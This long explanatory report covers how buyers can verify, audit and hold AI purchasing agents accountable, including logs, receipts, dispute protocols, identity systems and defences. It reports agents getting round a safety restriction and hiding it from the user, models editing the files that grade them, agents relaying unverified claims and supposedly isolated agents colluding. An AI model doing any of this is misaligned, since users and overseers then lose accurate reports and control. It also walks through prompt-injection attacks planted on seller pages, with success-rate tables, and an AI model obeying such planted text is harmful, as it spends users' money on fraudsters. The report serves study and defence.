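The workshop can check four of the eight claims before it pays. Only the first can be checked without an outside source, and the other three depend on the data sheet, the register and the supplier's willingness to honour its quote. Dividing the report into claims differently would change that share, but the last two claims are most of what the workshop pays a research agent for. Most reports are like this. A forecast of steel prices can be scored only afterwards, which is too late for the buyer who relied on it.

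The workshop could check more if, instead of the best supplier, it asked for a signed quote from a registered company for 400 bearings of the right size, at no more than €4.60 each, with delivery by Friday. Similarly, it is easier to check that a route is under 200 km than that it is the shortest. A short program can check the quotes, so the workshop can accept them from any stranger's agent. If it asks five agents and takes the lowest valid quote, four dishonest agents can't make it pay more than the honest agent's quote. But one of them could still win with a lower quote from a registered company that takes the money and never delivers.

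## Records, limits and recourse

Shops and banks have always faced fraud and mistakes. They limit how much one mistake can cost, keep records to settle disputes, and have ways to reverse a payment or claim compensation. Some engineers and lawyers want to handle AI agents the same way.

The best argument for this view is that some errors will get through any check. Suppose 1% of an agent's 10,000 orders are bad and the checks catch 99% of those. On average, one bad order gets through. If the agent can spend freely from a €200,000 account, that order could cost €200,000. A cap of €2,000 per order cuts the loss to €2,000. To get the same expected loss without the cap, the checks would have to catch 99.99% of bad orders. The cap also limits the loss whether the cause was a bug, a bribe or a planted instruction, even if nobody has recognised the problem.

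### Limits where the action takes effect

Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, describes the checks that the receiving side should run on every consequential request. For the bearing order, the supplier would:

1. check the operator's signature on the request, and refuse requests without one;
2. check that the workshop's permission covers this exact order and that it hasn't expired or been cancelled;
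3. apply its own limits, such as a maximum order for new customers, and ask a person at the workshop to confirm anything unusual or irreversible;
4. accept the order and issue a receipt if all three checks pass, or refuse with a reason.

The receipt goes to the person, who can then stop or challenge what the agent did.

The supplier's own limits matter most because many agents will carry no evidence. An agent that works inside the user's browser sends the same cookies and account details as the user. Loosemore therefore recommends treating a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, but not that a human pressed the button. A spending cap protects the supplier and the customer whether a human or an agent is acting.

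The request for confirmation has to reach the person by a route the agent doesn't control. If it appears in a browser window that the agent operates, a hijacked agent could click "yes" itself. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, warns that asking people to approve every action may encourage them to accept whatever the machine proposes, and suggests having them approve a defined batch at once.

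Few services need these checks urgently yet. Loosemore reports that visits to US shops from AI services grew 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base. Most of these visits came from people using AI for research.

### A log that exposes later edits

If an order goes wrong anyway, the workshop needs a record that nobody has quietly altered. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, adds one row to a log for every decision:

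1. Row $n$ contains its number and the decision $m_n$, written in a standard form.
2. The system computes the row's hash from these and from the hash of the previous row: $h_n = H(h_{n-1} ‖ n ‖ m_n)$.
3. A checking program recomputes all the hashes from the start and reports the first break, such as a missing number or a wrong hash.
4. The operator can copy the latest hash to a place where it can't change it later, such as a transparency log.

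Suppose row 57 records an order for €1,800, and someone changes it to €1,300. The recomputed $h_{57}$ no longer matches the stored one. A forger could replace $h_{57}$ and every later hash to make the log consistent again, and then only the copy from step 4 would reveal the change. The copy is also needed to detect that someone has cut off the last few rows, because a shortened chain is still valid. An operator that publishes the hash once a day can therefore rewrite up to a day of history undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the related point that customers still have to trust the operator if the log stays entirely within the operator's systems.

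A signature on a log entry proves that the holder of the key recorded its text, and a published hash proves that the entry existed by a certain time. Neither proves that the event happened as described or that the log includes every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors its log on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

### The entry that nobody wrote

Zhao illustrates the problem with a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, and every hash is correct. But the firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four emails from the agent's account.

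An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same three entries whether or not the agent sent a fourth email, so no check of that log alone can confirm that it sent only three, however good the signatures are. In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

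One unapproved email disproves such a claim, provided the record of approvals is complete, but confirming the claim requires independent evidence of every email. Zhao therefore recommends that a firm state in advance which policy and period its claim covers, which records would settle it, who writes them and how the auditor will decide. If the approval records for one hour are lost, the auditor should report that the emails from that hour are undecidable, not that they broke the policy.

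The workshop's bank statement already gives it an independent record of payments. Its purchasing agent could leave an order out of its own log but couldn't remove the payment from the bank's records. The research agent's website visits are harder to confirm because the workshop has no access to the websites' records.

### Receipts from the other side

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every service an agent calls should write a record of the call. In his protocol, Sello:

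1. The agent presents an access token that includes its owner's public key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't swap in another key.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request, then records the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts this record so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a transparency log.
4. The owner later looks up the entries for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts the records.

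A hijacked agent can't forge these receipts because it doesn't have the services' signing keys. A receipt takes 467 bytes and about 0.45 milliseconds of computing, not counting the time to send it to a public log.

There are still ways to hide an action. An agent that uses only services outside the scheme leaves no receipts. A log operator that holds 20 receipts can return only ten, and those ten will pass every check. A service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false record. The most immediate obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Sellers may be the easiest to persuade because they already send order confirmations and would only have to sign them, whereas a website that the research agent only reads normally sends no confirmation.

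### What content credentials show

Files can also carry signed records called content credentials, which follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A program that supports the standard attaches a signed manifest to a photo, video or document. The manifest contains a hash of the content, and it can name the device or software that made the file and list later edits. If someone crops the photo in another supporting program, that program adds a new manifest that refers to the earlier one. If someone alters the photo without updating the manifest, the hash no longer matches.

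Content credentials show who issued a file and what edits the software recorded, but not whether the content is true. A fraudulent supplier could photograph another company's warehouse and publish the picture with valid credentials. Missing credentials prove little, because anyone can remove them and most files never had any.

Figuera mentions a project that describes its receipts as content credentials for agent actions. The agent's own platform signs the receipts, so they have the same weakness as any log an operator keeps about itself.

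### Tracing a chain of agents

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user can't tell which agent made the mistake or who owes a refund.

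Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each participant record its own part under a shared identifier. They define four types of record:

- **Interaction records** contain what the user asked for and approved.
- **Action records** contain what happened where an action took effect, such as the booking.
- **Delegation records** show who passed which authority to whom.
- **Authorisation transition records** show when permissions changed.

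If a user asked for a fare under €200 and the user's agent passed the request on without the price limit, the delegation record would identify that agent as the source of the error. Records can also include attestations and be added to a transparency log. The design doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what it did, or operators that all collude.

The proposal is at an early stage. It is an individual draft, and the field names in its examples are placeholders. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a session on forming a working group. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request in July, but an AUDIT session did take place at its November meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

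### Terms and disputes

Records can settle a dispute only if the parties know what they agreed to and who will decide the dispute. When people trade, their messages and contracts usually provide the evidence. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* warns that when agents trade, the record may be partial, inconsistent between the parties or missing. *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026) reports that the association launched the protocol with the company Integra Ledger on 24 June 2026. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* lists Google, IBM and Wayfair among the protocol's supporters.

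Under the Legal Context Protocol, a seller publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website, with a link to its terms. The buyer tells its agent which jurisdictions and file formats to accept. In an example on the protocol's site, published terms are enough for a single cheap purchase, but an agent that commits to a minimum annual spend also signs a record of acceptance. At the highest level, the seller adds a way to resolve disputes, such as arbitration. According to the protocol's comparison with other schemes, AP2 and the card networks' agent schemes leave dispute resolution open.

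The launch announcement cites a Gartner projection that agents will handle $15 trillion of business purchases by 2028. The forecast covers all such purchases and doesn't measure how many transactions use the protocol.

### Escrow, bonds and insurance

Escrow would protect the workshop from a supplier that never ships. The workshop would pay €1,800 to a third party, which would release the money to the supplier when the bearings arrive, or refund it if they don't arrive by Friday. A courier's record can show that a parcel came, but someone has to open it to check that the bearings are the right size.

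For a research report that costs a few euros, an arbitrator would cost more than the purchase. For cheap and frequent transactions, the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* suggests that, before or around the time of payment, software compare what was promised with what was delivered. This guidance is advisory and leaves the choice of method to the parties. *Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP)* (Stone, 2026), also an individual draft, proposes a set of messages and stages for disputes between agents.

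A bond is money the seller deposits, which a cheated buyer can claim, much like the deposits that providers forfeit when an auditor catches them cheating. The bond has to cover everything the seller could take before the first claim succeeds. If a claim takes a week and the seller receives 50 orders a week at €1,800 each, a bond of less than €90,000 could leave some buyers unpaid.

Insurance spreads the cost across many buyers. If 1% of orders fail and each failure costs €1,800, the fair premium is €18 per order, plus the insurer's costs. For 10,000 orders with independent failures, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and would rarely see more than 130. But if all the purchasing agents run the same model, one flaw could affect every order. A 1% chance of 10,000 simultaneous failures has the same average cost, €180,000, but the insurer would need €18 million to pay the claims if they occurred.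 This risk is realistic because language models often make the same mistakes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) anticipates class actions over errors repeated across thousands or millions of transactions.

### Reputation when identities are cheap

Buyers could also avoid bad sellers by reading reviews. ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard, has a registry for agents' identities and another for feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied both on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May, and found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 feedback records.

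| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removing the flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

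The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can create unlimited other addresses and post reviews from them. Using many fake identities like this is called a Sybil attack. Suppose 20 genuine customers give a research agent an average score of 40 out of 100. Its owner adds 180 reviews of 100 from new addresses, and the average rises to 94. At the median prices, this costs about $10 on Ethereum and 50 cents on Base. A rival could use the same method to ruin an honest agent's score.

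*AgentValve* (2026), citing Xiong and colleagues, reports that more than 98% of the feedback records had neither a declared payment proof nor a link to a task. Requiring proof of payment would help, but an owner could still pay its own agent from another address and lose only the fees. Reviews should therefore probably count in proportion to the money the reviewer can't get back.

*AgentValve* limits how much trust honest participants extend to any part of the network. If they extend a total of €500 to a cluster of accounts, adding a thousand fake accounts to the cluster doesn't raise that total. But an honest newcomer whom nobody knows also starts with little or no trust.

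The registry for independent checks of agents' work might have provided better evidence than reviews, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks during their study.

### When the record comes too late

Critics object that records help only after the harm is done. A refund can make up for missing bearings, but not for leaked axle drawings. Some payments in stablecoins, digital currencies tied to ordinary money, are also irreversible. Preventing such harm requires limits on what an agent can do, and these should be strictest for actions nobody can undo. A purchasing agent might order bearings on its own but need a person's approval to send out a drawing.

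Another objection is that a hijacked agent can produce a perfect log. An agent that follows an instruction planted on a supplier's web page can truthfully record that it read the page and sent the report, and every service's receipt will match. If the log includes a copy of the page, an investigator may find the instruction and explain the bad report. But receipts can't show whether an agent's stated reasons for its choice are the real ones.

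The law also doesn't settle who pays for losses an agent causes. Loosemore points out that calling software an "agent" doesn't make it a legal person or determine who bears the loss. Zhao likewise distinguishes finding that an agent broke a policy from judging liability. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some high-risk systems to support automatic logging, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Consumer Finance Monitor raises the question of whether courts, legislatures or bodies such as the American Law Institute should write the rules.

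Companies can settle part of this by contract. The supplier's terms could require the workshop to pay for any order within a valid mandate, even if its agent chose badly. The research agent's operator could accept liability for false prices up to a fixed amount. Such terms don't bind a third party whom the agents harm, and they are worth little against an operator that has disappeared or can't pay.

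## Whether a verified agent is a well-behaved one

Contracts and insurance pay for harm after it happens. Most buyers would rather know beforehand how an agent will behave, but people disagree about how well its model, operator and permissions predict this.

Some argue that an agent's conduct follows from its configuration and permissions, so an agent with a known model, fixed instructions and enforced limits is unlikely to behave unexpectedly. Others reply that the same attested model can do harm if someone feeds it hostile text, or if it pursues its goal by a forbidden route. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which concerns agents on shared computing clusters, points out that a hijacked agent passes authentication and authorisation because it has valid credentials and stays within its permissions. Marchal and colleagues likewise give records of origin only a supporting role, and argue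 that trust in an agent should rest on its demonstrated competence, on claims that others can test, and on its conduct.

### A fraudulent order with valid papers

Suppose the purchasing agent is shopping for parts under the owner's $5,000 mandate. It has a valid certificate, runs in an enclave that attests to the promised model, and keeps an accurate log. While looking for 200 wheel hubs, it reads a seller's page with a hidden instruction for purchasing software to treat this seller as the approved supplier and pay in advance. The agent orders 200 hubs at $24 each, $4,800 in total, but the seller is a fraudster and never delivers them.

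The seven views give different results for this order:

- **Mathematical proof** would not have stopped it. The proof covers the text the model read, including the hidden sentence, and correctly shows that the promised model produced this order from it.
- **Re-running the model** would not have stopped it either, because the auditor feeds the model the same page. A second run without the hidden sentence would reveal its effect, but an auditor who is looking for a swapped model has no reason to try one.
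- **Secure hardware** attests to the same program whether or not the model obeys the page. A policy enforced inside the enclave blocks the order only if the order breaks one of its rules.
- **Identity and permission** checks all pass. The fraudster can get a genuine certificate for its own domain, hubs are parts, and $4,800 is below $5,000. A list of approved sellers in the mandate would have blocked the order.
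- **Agreement among agents** works if the agents read different pages. If only one of five finds the fraudster's page, the other four can outvote it. If all five read it, they may all recommend the fraudster.
- **Checking the result** catches a fraudster who isn't in the company register, but not one with a registered company and a plausible signed quote.
- **Records and recourse** don't prevent the order, but escrow would have saved the money, since the hubs never came.

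Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on AP2, Google's payment protocol. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a merchant hides an instruction such as "always rank this product first" in a product description. The shopping agent obeys, and the cart and payment mandates are still cryptographically valid. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) finds the same gap in related payment schemes, which authenticate the parties or the documents but don't inspect what the merchant writes.

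A merchant can also attack before anyone signs. In a scenario from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), the merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 camera may need a limit of $80. The user accepts this and signs, and the merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. A narrow mandate therefore helps only if the merchant can't influence its limits.

### How often planted text works

How often prompt injection succeeds depends on the model, the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards around the model. Three sets of tests from the second half of 2026 cover a wide range of these conditions.

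In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports on several tests that subject the model to attacks. One replays 1,130 attacks that people devised for a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Another uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on coding tasks. In a third, professional testers attack an agent that uses a web browser.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from injections on real websites that a browser agent had visited. They first replayed each injection unchanged. If it failed, one model worked out why and another rewrote it, for up to 64 attempts in all.

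Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*) had 16 agents search together for a prompt injection that worked, sharing notes and their best attempts. The goal was always to make the target agent take a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a chemistry lesson. This tests whether a model follows the right person's instructions, separately from whether it recognises harm. The fraudulent hub order resembles these cases, since buying hubs doesn't look dangerous.

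The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Model and safeguards | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's stored attacks | 15 | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 2.0% |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol, public service | 20.0% |
| Shade, coding | 200 | Opus 5, no added safeguards | 13 of 40 |
| | | Opus 5 with injection detectors | 4 of 40 |
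| Professional testers, browser | 10 | Opus 5, no added safeguards | 11 of 129 |
| | | Opus 5, detectors and action filter | 0 of 129 |
| BrowseSafe++, rewritten attacks | 64 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.7% |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 65.2% |
| | | Kimi K2 | 95.4% |
| DeepMind's 16 agents | 320 | Gemini 4 Argon, outer defences off | 34% |
| | | Gemini 3.8 Flash, outer defences off | 90% |
| | | Kimi K3 | 99% |

A low success rate per attempt can still be a serious problem. Only 0.56% of Shade's attempts on Opus 5 worked, but the successful ones broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. A fraudster with a public web page doesn't need many attempts on one agent, because many agents can read the same page. A single stored attack had a 0.2% success rate against Opus 5. At that rate, a page that 10,000 agents read would hijack about 20 of them.

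Stored attacks also understate the risk. The injections in BrowseSafe++ worked on only 0.5–4.0% of tasks when replayed unchanged. Attack success depends on the model the attacker uses as well. Kurakin and colleagues' 16 attacking agents never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts when they ran on weaker Gemini models. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they beat it in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within the full 320. A model's published attack success rate may therefore be out of date once attackers can use a better model.

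These figures support both sides of the dispute. Under the same attack, Sonnet 5 was about a third as vulnerable as Kimi K2, so a buyer who knows the model knows a lot about the risk. A proof or attestation also lets the buyer apply a published rate to this particular agent, because a low rate for Opus 5 is irrelevant if the operator secretly runs a cheaper model. But the safeguards can matter more than the model. In the browser test, Claude Mythos 5 failed in 71 of 129 scenarios on its own and in none with the full safeguards. An attestation that names only the model would not show whether those safeguards were in place.

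The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts Opus 5's zero failures in 129 scenarios with OpenAI's admission in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Zero failures in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and Anthropic ran the test on its own product. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's outer defences on and still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, using at most 25 attempts per scenario.

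Buyers also have trouble finding comparable figures. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3, and found that Anthropic reported injection rates for four settings, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

### From one agent to the next

The fraudster doesn't have to make any agent do something unusual. Chen and colleagues separated attacks that only change an agent's answer from attacks that make it change something else, such as a file or an account. Against Sonnet 5, the rewritten attacks succeeded on 40.6% of the answer-only goals and 7.9% of the goals that required such a change. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%.

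If the workshop uses a separate research agent, an attacker only needs to change that agent's answer, because the purchasing agent orders from the top of the research agent's list. The report may then contain a false recommendation but no instructions, so a detector that screens the purchasing agent's input for planted instructions would miss the attack.

Few studies measure how often agents pass on errors like this. Anthropic had another of its models review a draft of the Opus 5 assessment against internal records. That model found reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that when Opus 5 directs other agents, it can pass their claims on to the user without verifying them. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable and plans to analyse such settings, but did not publish how often this happens.

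Using different models gives limited protection against attacks. NIST, the US standards agency, found families of attacks that often worked across models and scenarios. Attacks that beat a robust model were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. In BrowseSafe++, attacks succeeded against all seven models on 27.7% of the tasks, although the attacker wrote a separate text for each model.

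Agents can also influence each other without an outside attacker. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and acted together.

### Keeping authority fixed while the agent learns

An agent may break rules just to finish its task. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the agent had the correct identity and model, but it reasoned its way past an instruction not to fetch web pages with command-line tools, fetched one anyway and didn't tell the user.

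The risk may grow if agents learn from experience, because an agent that passed an audit in March may behave differently by June. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, propose keeping the agent's authority fixed and letting everything else change. The operator writes down a ceiling, the set of effects the agent may have. The system hashes this record each time the agent starts, so anyone can check that the record is unchanged. The agent's memory, skills and even weights can change without changing the hash.

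Every action then has to pass a gate that the agent can't modify. The gate looks at what the action would do, whatever the agent calls it, and allows the action only if

$$A(\pi) \sqsubseteq \ell_S,$$

where $\pi$ is the proposed action, $A(\pi)$ is the gate's estimate of everything it could do, $\ell_S$ is the ceiling, and $\sqsubseteq$ means "uses no more authority than". The workshop's ceiling might include reading web pages, reading the axle drawings and ordering parts, but not sending drawings to outsiders. If the agent wrongly learns that suppliers give discounts to customers who share drawings, it can propose to send one, and the gate refuses.

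The gate also has to check combinations of steps. An agent may be allowed to read a drawing and to write to a supplier, but if it puts the drawing in an order's comment field, it leaks the drawing. A filter that checks each step against a list of names would let both steps through. Qin and colleagues therefore treat the flow of protected data to an outsider as a separate effect, which appears only when the steps occur together.

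They prove that the probability of the agent ever exceeding its ceiling during $n$ checks is at most

$$\delta_A(n) + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \delta_{\text{hash}}.$$

The three terms are the probabilities that the gate underestimates an effect, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone forges the record behind the hash. None of them depends on what the agent has learned. Bad lessons can make the agent useless, but they can't give it more authority. The operator can raise the ceiling only with a signed change, which produces a new hash.

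The experiments had two open models with about 7 billion parameters repair faulty programs. When repeatedly told that their program was still failing, one model proposed editing the file that graded it in 27% of runs, and the other did so in 31%. On each model's worst task, this happened in all 12 runs. The gate blocked every such edit.

Qin and colleagues also attacked the gate with 32 disguised actions. A list of forbidden names let through 75% of them, while a version that traced which files a program opened let through none. With only 32 attempts, the second version's true rate could be as high as 9%. The tests covered a narrow set of file operations, and no gate can perfectly predict the effects of arbitrary programs.

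This is better than relying on the model to behave, but it wouldn't have saved the workshop's $4,800. Ordering parts is within the ceiling, so the gate would have let the agent buy them from the fraudster.

### Three ways to narrow the gap

The simplest response is to narrow the agent's permissions so that it can do little harm. A list of approved sellers would block the fraudulent order, but it would also prevent the agent from finding new suppliers. The owner could instead let the agent spend at most $300 on a first order from an unknown seller and require a person's approval above that. This would reduce the most the fraudster could take without approval from $4,800 to $300, unless the fraudster returned under several names.

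Another defence is to separate data from instructions. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists a design called plan-then-execute, in which the agent decides on its steps before it reads any untrusted text. For instance, it might plan to read the price and size on ten pages and order the cheapest hubs that fit. A planted instruction then can't add a step. But the fraudster can still falsely advertise hubs at $19 and win under the agent's own rule, so the design doesn't protect against false facts.

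Simpler versions work less reliably. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models, many of them older, on long command-line tasks. Planted instructions succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. On a subset chosen because attacks often worked, adding warnings to the agent's prompt cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models then completed fewer tasks. With general-purpose safety classifiers, the success rate was still about 44%.

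A detector trained to spot injections may do better. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model recognised it as an attack when asked separately, which suggests that the check should be a separate step. Their own small detector missed about 2–8% of attacks, depending on page format, and wrongly flagged 1.35–7.4% of harmless pages. At the 1.35% rate, an agent that reads 20 supplier pages per search would get at least one false alarm in about a quarter of its searches. With GPT-6 Astra as the detector, it would get at least one in about 95% of searches.

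The remaining reply is to attest the safeguards as well as the model. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the operator loads its private agent into an open-source program that runs inside an enclave and contains a public guardrail, which filters the agent's inputs and outputs. With each response, the user receives an attestation that covers the program's measurement and a hash of the response. This lets the user check that the response passed through the known guardrail without seeing the agent's code.

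The attestation shows that the guardrail ran, but not that it was right. If a guardrail misses 5% of attacks, it still misses 5% when attested. But a buyer can test a public guardrail and look up its error rates, which is impossible if the operator only promises to be careful. *Attestation is All You Need* suggests adding "behavioral attestation", a continuous check that an agent's actions stay within the behaviour its operator authorised. For the hub order, someone would still have to define that behaviour precisely enough to exclude the fraudster.

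### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could measure how much each safeguard adds by giving agents the same purchasing tasks under every combination of safeguards. Each task would have a clean version and one with a fraudulent seller. Four safeguards (seller limits, plan-then-execute, an attested detector and a model trained to resist injection) make 16 combinations, including one with only the certificate, attested model and mandate. The attacker would get the same number of attempts against each combination and could adapt to it, since replaying stored attacks would overstate how well every safeguard works. The researchers would record how much money reached the fraudster and how many honest orders went through.

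At the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), it takes about 200 tasks per combination to tell a 20% success rate from 10%. Telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300, and the best systems already have success rates that low.

The same data could test the dispute. One group of forecasters would predict each agent's losses from only its model, operator and permission. A second group would also see the safeguards and what the attacker could write on the pages the agent reads. If both groups predicted about equally well, verifying the agent would be nearly enough to predict its conduct. If the second group did much better, buyers would need attested safeguards and some control over what the agent reads.

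## Who controls agent identity, and what it reveals

A certificate may predict little about an agent's conduct, but buyers and sellers still want to know who is responsible for the agent, so somebody has to issue the certificate. A supplier that checks the workshop's purchasing agent follows a chain of signatures back to a root of trust. Whoever holds that root can vouch for a fake agent, cut off a real one, and perhaps learn where each agent goes. People who agree that agents need identities still disagree about who should hold the root and what the holder should be allowed to learn.

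For secure hardware, the chip makers hold it. For agents' identities, there are four main candidates.

| Holder of the root | Who can admit an agent | Who can refuse it | Who can revoke it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | The agency that issues codes | The same agency | The same agency | The agency, if services check codes with its servers |
| Domain-name and certificate companies | Any issuer, after a check of the domain | Each issuer, though another may accept | The issuer, or a browser maker that drops the issuer | Anyone, for registrations in a public log |
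| Large platform | The platform | The platform | The platform | The platform, for everything the agent does there |
| Open ledger | Anyone who pays the fee | Nobody | Only the owner | Everyone, permanently |

### What a compromised root does

In July 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue false certificates, including one that covered every address under google.com. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn the public. For weeks, someone able to redirect internet traffic in Iran used that certificate to pose as Google. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted 531 false certificates and found that browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the Google one.

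Most browsers gave no warning because the signatures were valid, but Chrome did because Google had built in a list of the keys that real Google certificates could use. A user in Iran reported the warning in late August. Browser makers then stopped trusting all DigiNotar certificates, including those of honest customers such as Dutch government sites. The company went bankrupt within weeks.

Google's engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, under which issuers enter certificates in transparency logs. Since 2018, Chrome has required evidence of logging for new certificates. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. A subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued it days earlier during a test.

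A public log lets the owner of a name find out that an issuer has signed a false certificate, though it doesn't stop the issuer from signing one. The Agent Name Service copies this idea. A drawback is that competitors can see when a company registers a new agent.

### State codes for agents

By June 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation had released the country's first national standard for connecting agents. The state broadcaster CCTV described the aim as a "closed-loop system" with unified identity management for all agents, according to Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026). *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) lists the standard's seven parts, which include identity codes, descriptions of what agents can do, and rules for calling tools. At a conference in Beijing, agents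 serving key industries received more than 2,000 unique, traceable codes.

So far, such a code identifies an agent but doesn't establish its authority to act for someone. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards for agent identifiers, but Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* points out that it doesn't yet say how a service should authenticate an agent or check its authority. The plan also aims to raise the adoption of smart devices and agents from 40% to more than 90% by 2030, without explaining how it calculates the figure. If agents become that common, what the issuer of their codes can see will matter a great deal.

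How much the codes reveal depends on how services check them. If every service asks a central server whether a code is valid, the server's owner collects a list of each agent's visits. If services verify a signature themselves and download the whole list of cancelled codes, as KYA-OS allows, the issuer learns only that a service fetched the list. It is unclear from published accounts which method China's standard uses.

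Estonia's approach to agent identity starts from permissions. In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved an advisory council's proposal to give agents their own digital identities. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) lists some of the government's examples, including an agent that may only view data and one that may act only within a financial limit. Bug's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente* reports that an agent currently has to use a person's entire digital identity because it can't legally sign anything itself. It adds that Michal gave no start date and didn't explain who would be liable for an agent's mistakes.

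In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) describes Estonia's plan for agents as an extension of the country's existing system for delegating authority, and rejects the suggestion in some headlines that it would grant agents legal rights. He stresses that this is his personal view, not government policy.

A state has advantages as an issuer because it already registers people and companies, and its courts can hold them liable. But its codes may mean little abroad. A European workshop would need a reason to trust a Chinese code, as would a Chinese supplier to trust an Estonian one. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) argues that the EU, the United States and China are developing "fundamentally incompatible" rules for AI in general. China evidently hopes that others will adopt its standard, since it plans English, Russian and Arabic versions.

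### Amazon refuses Muse

Meta launched Muse, an agent that shops and runs errands for its users, on 8 September 2026. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse from its store after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed this in a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

According to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*, Amazon said it blocked Muse because Meta hadn't told it the agent would use the store, and because Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Muse can also open account pages and order histories, so to Amazon it is an undisclosed third party in its customers' accounts. Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks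 Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*.

Meta didn't immediately comment on the block. At launch, it said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Muse asks users to confirm purchases, and a second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

Amazon might have kept Muse out even if it had identified itself, because Amazon prohibits other companies' automated shopping tools. Amazon compares its position with that of restaurants and airlines, which usually agree before a delivery app or travel agency sells for them. Yet Amazon's own Buy for Me tool, which buys from other brands' sites, identifies itself but includes brands unless they opt out. Amazon also earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and an agent can skip the advertisements.

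By late November, the two companies were discussing an end to the block (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). They had not yet reached an agreement, and advertising and the display of search results were among the main issues, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*. So a platform can also use its power to refuse agents as a bargaining tool. The e-commerce company Shopify, by contrast, let Muse complete purchases.

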